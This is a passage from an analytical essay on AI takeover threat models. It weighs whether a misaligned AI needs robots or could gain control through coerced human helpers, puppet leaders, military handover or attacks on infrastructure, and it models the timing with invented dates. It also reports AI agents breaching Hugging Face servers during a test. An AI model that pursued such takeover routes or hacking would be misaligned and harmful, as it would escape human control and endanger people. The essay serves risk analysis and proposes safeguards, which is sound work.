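Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, doubts that current AI is close to dangerous for a different reason. In a 2022 position paper he asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours. He often adds that a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher without training. In 2024 he wrote that we need at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before anyone works urgently on controlling AI much smarter than people.

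His explanation is that children and animals have learned how the world behaves by watching it, and text can't teach that. By his rough estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and about 2 megabytes a second pass from the eyes to the brain:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 10^14 bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a leading language model. LeCun concludes that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and that AI needs to learn to predict the physical world, largely from video.

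This is a strong argument about how efficiently machines learn, but it doesn't show how capable they can become. Waymo's cars needed far more than twenty hours of practice, and they now carry passengers without a driver. The argument is even weaker when applied to danger. LeCun may well be right that the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood the physical world less well than a cat does, but they still got into dozens of servers. His premise is reassuring only if an AI can't do great harm until it understands the physical world, and that assumption is close to the robot requirement itself.

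### What could stand in for robots

An AI could use people in place of robots. Lee agrees that it could run a whole society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do as they are told, possibly a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Much depends on how many people the AI would need. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough, so she would like somebody to track it over time. Specialised machines could bring the number down long before humanoids work well. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. If thirty million people do the work now, automating 99% of it would leave 300,000 and would not require general-purpose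 robots. Those people would still be spread across the world, and Lee doubts that the number could fall to the thousands.

An AI that ruled through people might later build robots to replace them. The scenario in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* begins with an AI that secretly controls a country through human puppets, such as a president who follows its advice. The AI then builds robots to operate machinery designed for people. The country is most vulnerable to outside attack while the AI is building the robots. In this scenario, the AI needs robots to kill everyone but not to govern the country.

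An AI could also cause a catastrophe through systems people have already built. Power grids, pipelines and water systems run on software that AI agents are learning to attack, and a biological weapon requires physical work only at the start. Neither kind of attack requires the AI to keep an obedient workforce for years. But either could cut off the AI's own electricity, so these attacks are better suited to causing a disaster than to gaining lasting control.

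Institutions might also hand over control because they think they have to. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to the police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. If AI finds security flaws faster than people can, companies will need AI to fix them. If other countries' armies run on AI, every country will want the same for its own. Cotra thinks every military could eventually depend entirely on AI, and that the systems running rival armies might cooperate against their governments. She also worries that one company's lead could make everyone else depend on its AI for protection. She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law instead of the company.

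The LessWrong post "Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over", which Steckler cites as a summary of the field, makes a similar argument, in which people build the weapons for their own reasons and the AI needs only to gain control of them. This scenario does require robots, but military robots can be much less capable than ones that have to keep a chip factory running. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, expects that within twenty years AI will make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private companies, including soldiers and police. Steckler thinks such a rapid change is very unlikely, and floppy disks have stayed in use for longer than that.

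The AI might not need to meet Steckler's condition of wanting to overthrow governments. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a head of state, a general or an AI company's leaders could use AI to seize a country, because AI workers could be loyal only to them, sometimes secretly. Such a coup would leave people in charge, though, so it would be an AI takeover only if they later lost control of the AI.

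### Three dates that people confuse

Many disagreements about whether AI must wait for robots come from people having different events in mind. It helps to separate three dates.

| Date | What becomes possible | Does it depend on robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage date | AI could kill huge numbers of people or wreck a country's essential services | Hardly: software, existing infrastructure or a few human helpers could be enough |
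| Control date | People could lose control of their institutions for good | Partly: robots make control easier to keep |
| Self-sufficiency date | AI could run an economy without people | Almost entirely, unless machines of a very different kind come first |

The facts about mines and chip factories are strong evidence about the self-sufficiency date. The exception in the table is a newer form of the nanotechnology route. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee says this might take decades.

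Extinction could come before AI is self-sufficient. Cotra says an AI would seem to need self-sufficiency to drive humanity extinct, which makes sense if the AI intends to survive. But an AI that miscalculated, or didn't care whether it survived, could kill people before it could replace them. So could an AI that expected enough of them to live, as in Clymer's story.

The control date is the hardest to settle. Electricians and miners could in principle refuse to work for an AI, but dictators also depend on millions of workers, and often stay in power because those workers can't organise a refusal all at once. An AI that watched everyone's messages would be even better at preventing one. This is a serious problem for the claim that an AI needs robots to take control. But dictators also fall, often because soldiers won't shoot, and a takeover has to be irreversible.

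Robots could remove that last safeguard. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a lab for the safety of AI that acts in the physical world, write that a coup now needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, while a sufficiently automated army would need only a few people at the top. They also point out that automation is hard to undo, because once people have redesigned a warehouse or port around machines, they lose the practical knowledge needed to run it without them. So an AI might gain control through human helpers before capable robots exist, but need robots to make that control permanent.

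On Cold Takes, Karnofsky defined the defeat of humanity as everyone being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. This definition groups outcomes with different requirements. An AI would need robots to replace workers it had killed, but it could put enslaved workers to use at once.

A warning shot could help in the time between the damage date and the control date. In a debate with Liron Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the security entrepreneur Zack Korman said that bad things can happen without causing extinction, and that people then get a chance to stop whatever caused them. Shapira replied that he couldn't see anyone with a red button at the AI companies. Korman thought a president could order drone strikes on the data centres if all else failed. His optimism depends on the control date coming well after the damage date, and slow progress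 in robotics delays the control date only if AI can't gain lasting control through people.

### A simple model of the routes

A small model shows how much robots matter. Suppose an AI has several routes to lasting control, and each needs a set of abilities. A route opens when the last of its abilities arrives, and the danger begins when the earliest route opens. The dates here are invented:

- Digital skills, such as hacking, planning and persuasion, are good enough in 2028.
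- An AI can find and manage enough human helpers in 2030.
- General-purpose robots can do most physical work in 2038.

Both routes need digital skills. The human route also needs helpers and opens in 2030, while the robot route also needs robots and opens in 2038. If both can work, the danger begins in 2030 regardless of progress in robotics.

Now let q be the probability that the human route is closed, because people refuse, or because banks, employers and police catch the AI before it has enough helpers. Then the danger begins in 2038 with probability q and in 2030 otherwise, and the expected date is

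(1 − q) × 2030 + q × 2038 = 2030 + 8q

The strict robot requirement is the claim that q = 1. The last column of the table shows what happens if robots take ten years longer.

| Probability that the human route is closed (q) | Expected date if robots arrive in 2038 | Expected date if robots arrive in 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 0.3 | 2032.4 | 2035.4 |
| 0.9 | 2037.2 | 2046.2 |
| 1 | 2038 | 2048 |

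Each year of delay in robotics postpones the expected date of catastrophe by q years, where q is the probability that people would refuse to help the AI. Clumsy robots should therefore greatly reassure someone who thinks people would almost certainly refuse, but hardly matter to someone who thinks helpers would be easy to find. Two people who agree about robots can still disagree about how much time there is if they disagree about how likely people are to help.

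The expected date of 2037.2 can mislead because it is an average of the possible start dates and not one of them. At q = 0.9, there is a 10% chance that the danger begins in 2030, and anyone who planned for 2037 would then be seven years late. Being late would do so much harm that this 10% chance matters more than the average.

The model also treats the arrival of robots as independent of progress in digital skills, which Cotra would reject. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) imagines that in about 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as robotics and batteries. She asks how many years of progress at the old pace those fields would then make in each calendar year. If the answer were three, the ten years of robotics progress left after 2028 would take about three years and four months, and the robot route would open in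 2031. The expected date would then be about 2030 + 1.3q, so even certainty that people would refuse to help would push it back by little more than a year.

Lee would say that a smarter designer doesn't make factories, mines and safety approvals three times as fast, and his sidewalk robots are some evidence for that. Cotra suspects that people now disagree mostly about this. She thinks many who aren't very worried about AI expect it to match human intelligence soon but to change the physical world slowly.

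Adding routes usually brings the expected date forward. Suppose there is an even chance that armies hand over control by 2033, independent of whether people help. At q = 0.9, the expected date then moves from 2037.2 to about 2035. But the vigilance that kept people from helping would probably make armies more careful too. So the model exaggerates the effect of an extra route, just as multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a single story exaggerates how safe we are.

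Checks on DNA orders, on company ownership and on what AI agents may do with money make it harder for an AI to cause a catastrophe by working through people. Most of these checks would be worth having whatever happens in robotics.

### What the forecasts count

Forecasts of when "general" AI will arrive don't settle these dates, because their definitions differ greatly in how much physical work they include. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog, if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the number of years in their forecast.

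| Forecast | Physical work in the definition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" AI | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | Left out: better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Cotra, self-sufficient AI | Everything, including mining and making chips | More likely than not within ten years |
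| Lee, self-sufficient AI | The same | Median of fifty years |

Metaculus is a website where people make forecasts and compare their track records. The dates in the table are from July 2026. Metaculus's "weakly general" system has to hold a typed conversation convincingly, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics test and learn an old video game. The "first general" system has to pass a longer and harder conversation test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs and use suitable robot arms to build the car.

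The harder question includes a harder conversation test as well as building the car, so we can't tell how much of the four-year gap between the two questions is due to robots lagging behind. Building the car is also a modest test of physical competence, since a robot that could do it might still be useless at repairing a power line in a storm.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect a system with no physical duties in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Metaculus's forecast for a system that has to assemble a model car is eighteen years earlier. Leaving out physical work doesn't necessarily make a forecast earlier. The institute set a very high standard for mental work, and it asked different people. Anyone who compares the two dates without reading the definitions could conclude that robots will arrive before AI replaces office workers.

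Cotra and Lee give a better comparison because they discuss the same milestone, AI self-sufficiency. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but expects robot bodies to take decades longer. Cotra expects the mental abilities to speed up the work on bodies. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), she said self-sufficiency was plausible in five to ten years.

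On her blog she divides the path there into stages by asking what would happen if all the people in an industry stopped working. In farming, output would fall to zero, because tractors can't get to the field without people. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines could keep producing at least something without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would do more harm than losing the people, and "supremacy" when involving people only makes the results worse, as in chess.

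Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks self-sufficiency then depends mainly on manufacturing and deploying enough robots. Lee's objections all concern this last step.

None of these forecasts gives a date for when AI could cause damage. An AI doesn't need to outperform 90% of lawyers or be able to build a model car to find a flaw in a hospital's software.

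### Whether slow deployment is enough

Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, thinks relying on such dates at all is a mistake. In the model's terms, the people he accuses of taking false comfort treat 2038 as a known date.

Narayanan argues that we don't need to predict breakthroughs, because even a successful technology takes a long time to spread. Factories took about forty years to replace steam with electricity. Governments had more than a decade of Waymo's road tests in which to plan for the drivers who would lose their jobs, but many are only now reacting, some by proposing bans. He advises preparing during the time between invention and widespread use, which people often waste.

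This argument is convincing about the self-sufficiency date, since mines and power stations change slowly. It is fairly convincing about a military handover, and Steckler's cavalry is another example. But it doesn't apply well to the damage date. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could adopt them. A developer can run tens of thousands of copies of a model on the day it finishes training. The slow spread of robots through the economy gives people time to prepare for them, but people need defences against hacking agents as soon as the first developer has such agents.

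Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected AI to disrupt society before robots or superintelligence arrived. He argued in the foundation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) that the main danger was states collapsing as AI compressed thousands of years of economic change into a couple of months, rather than an AI waking up and destroying humanity. AI that matched human experts could be copied into billions of workers, and even weaker AI could overwhelm the institutions needed to manage later dangers. He concluded that if people mishandle superintelligence, it will probably be because they adapted badly to what came before it.

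Hammond based the economic part on the Solow model, a standard model of growth in which doubling both workers and capital (machines, buildings and equipment) doubles output. He acknowledged that capital would be the limit. In a common version of the model, output is proportional to

K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where K is capital and L is labour. If AI multiplied labour by ten and capital stayed the same, output would rise only about 4.6 times. Further growth would need more factories and power stations, which take years to build, so "a couple of months" doesn't fit well with Hammond's own limit. By 2026 the disruption was also slower than he had feared. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted rapid improvements in AI were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are.

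Hammond's claim about order doesn't depend on that speed. Courts, regulators and police forces can fall behind well before the economy is transformed. For example, a state took four months to sue over the Hugging Face attack. How well these institutions work also affects q. An AI looking for human helpers has to get past banks that check who owns a company, employers who verify that a manager exists, and police who follow up a strange report. If AI-written fraud and false alarms overwhelm these checks, getting human help becomes easier while robots are still learning simple physical tasks such as folding shirts.
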